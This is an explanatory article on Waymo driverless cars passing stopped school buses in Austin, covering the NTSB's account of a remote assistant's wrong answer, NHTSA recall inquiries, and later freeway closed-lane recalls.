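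In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. More violations followed on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, bringing the total to 24. The district's transport director said some of the cars hadn't stopped for the bus at all. That doesn't match the recalled fault, in which a car slows or stops and then drives on too soon.

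### The wrong answer on 12 January

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one of these cases. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a bus was picking up children on a four-lane road in Austin, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

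The car then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four before the Waymo and one after it. Nobody crashed, and the NTSB is still investigating the cause.

This sequence differs from the one in the recall report. The car had stopped correctly, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that it moved to make way for the bus. Its system was uncertain about what it had detected, and the car started moving again because the assistant gave a wrong answer.

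A wrong "No" can send the car past children, while a wrong "Yes" only makes it wait a little longer, so the car should need stronger evidence to leave than to stay. For example, it could confirm with its own cameras that the lights are off and the arm is in. Asking a second assistant would help less than it seems to. If each assistant is wrong once in 1,000 answers, both would be wrong once in a million only if their errors were independent, and two people looking at the same unclear video may well make the same mistake.

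The developer can test for this too by giving the car a wrong "No" in each of the 48 school bus cases. NHTSA had identified the issue before the incident. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance and the criteria for proceeding past a stopped bus. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped bus, which is needed to calculate a violation rate.

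### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles with the company's fifth-generation system. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo completed the fix, and that NHTSA will also look for their causes. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to the opening document cited in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

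The later incidents have at least three possible explanations. The fix may have covered only some of the situations in which a car tries to make way. The cars may have had a separate fault, such as failing to recognise a bus's signals. Or remote assistants may have given wrong answers, as happened on 12 January. Different incidents may have different causes, and nobody has shown that any of the incidents had the same cause as the original recall.

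Austin's figures are consistent with a separate, older fault but don't prove one. The 19 violations before the fix happened over about 12 weeks, a rate of 1.5 a week. If all 12 citations in the recall report are among those 19, the recalled fault doesn't account for the other seven, or about 0.6 a week. The five violations after the fix happened over roughly five school weeks, allowing for holidays. If the fix had removed the recalled fault and left the rate of other violations unchanged, there would be about a 15% chance of seeing five or more in that time. The numbers are too small to rule out a fix that only partly worked.

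Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March". This doesn't contradict NHTSA, because the incidents after the fix could have happened between November and March. It is also good evidence of progress, since at the earlier rate Austin alone would have recorded about 30 violations in 20 school weeks. This comparison assumes that the cars still meet as many school buses and that school districts still issue tickets as consistently. Citations also leave out violations that no camera or police officer recorded.

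### A later remedy that also fell short

On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two more recalls, which appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had fixed before filing.

The other concerns closed freeway lanes, a problem similar to the one behind the construction-zone recall in June. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes that workers had closed with cones. None of these incidents led to a collision or injury.

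California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway driving nationwide. Waymo has not yet found a permanent remedy. Keeping the cars off freeways limits Waymo's service, but unlike the 6 November update, it works even if engineers have misunderstood the fault.
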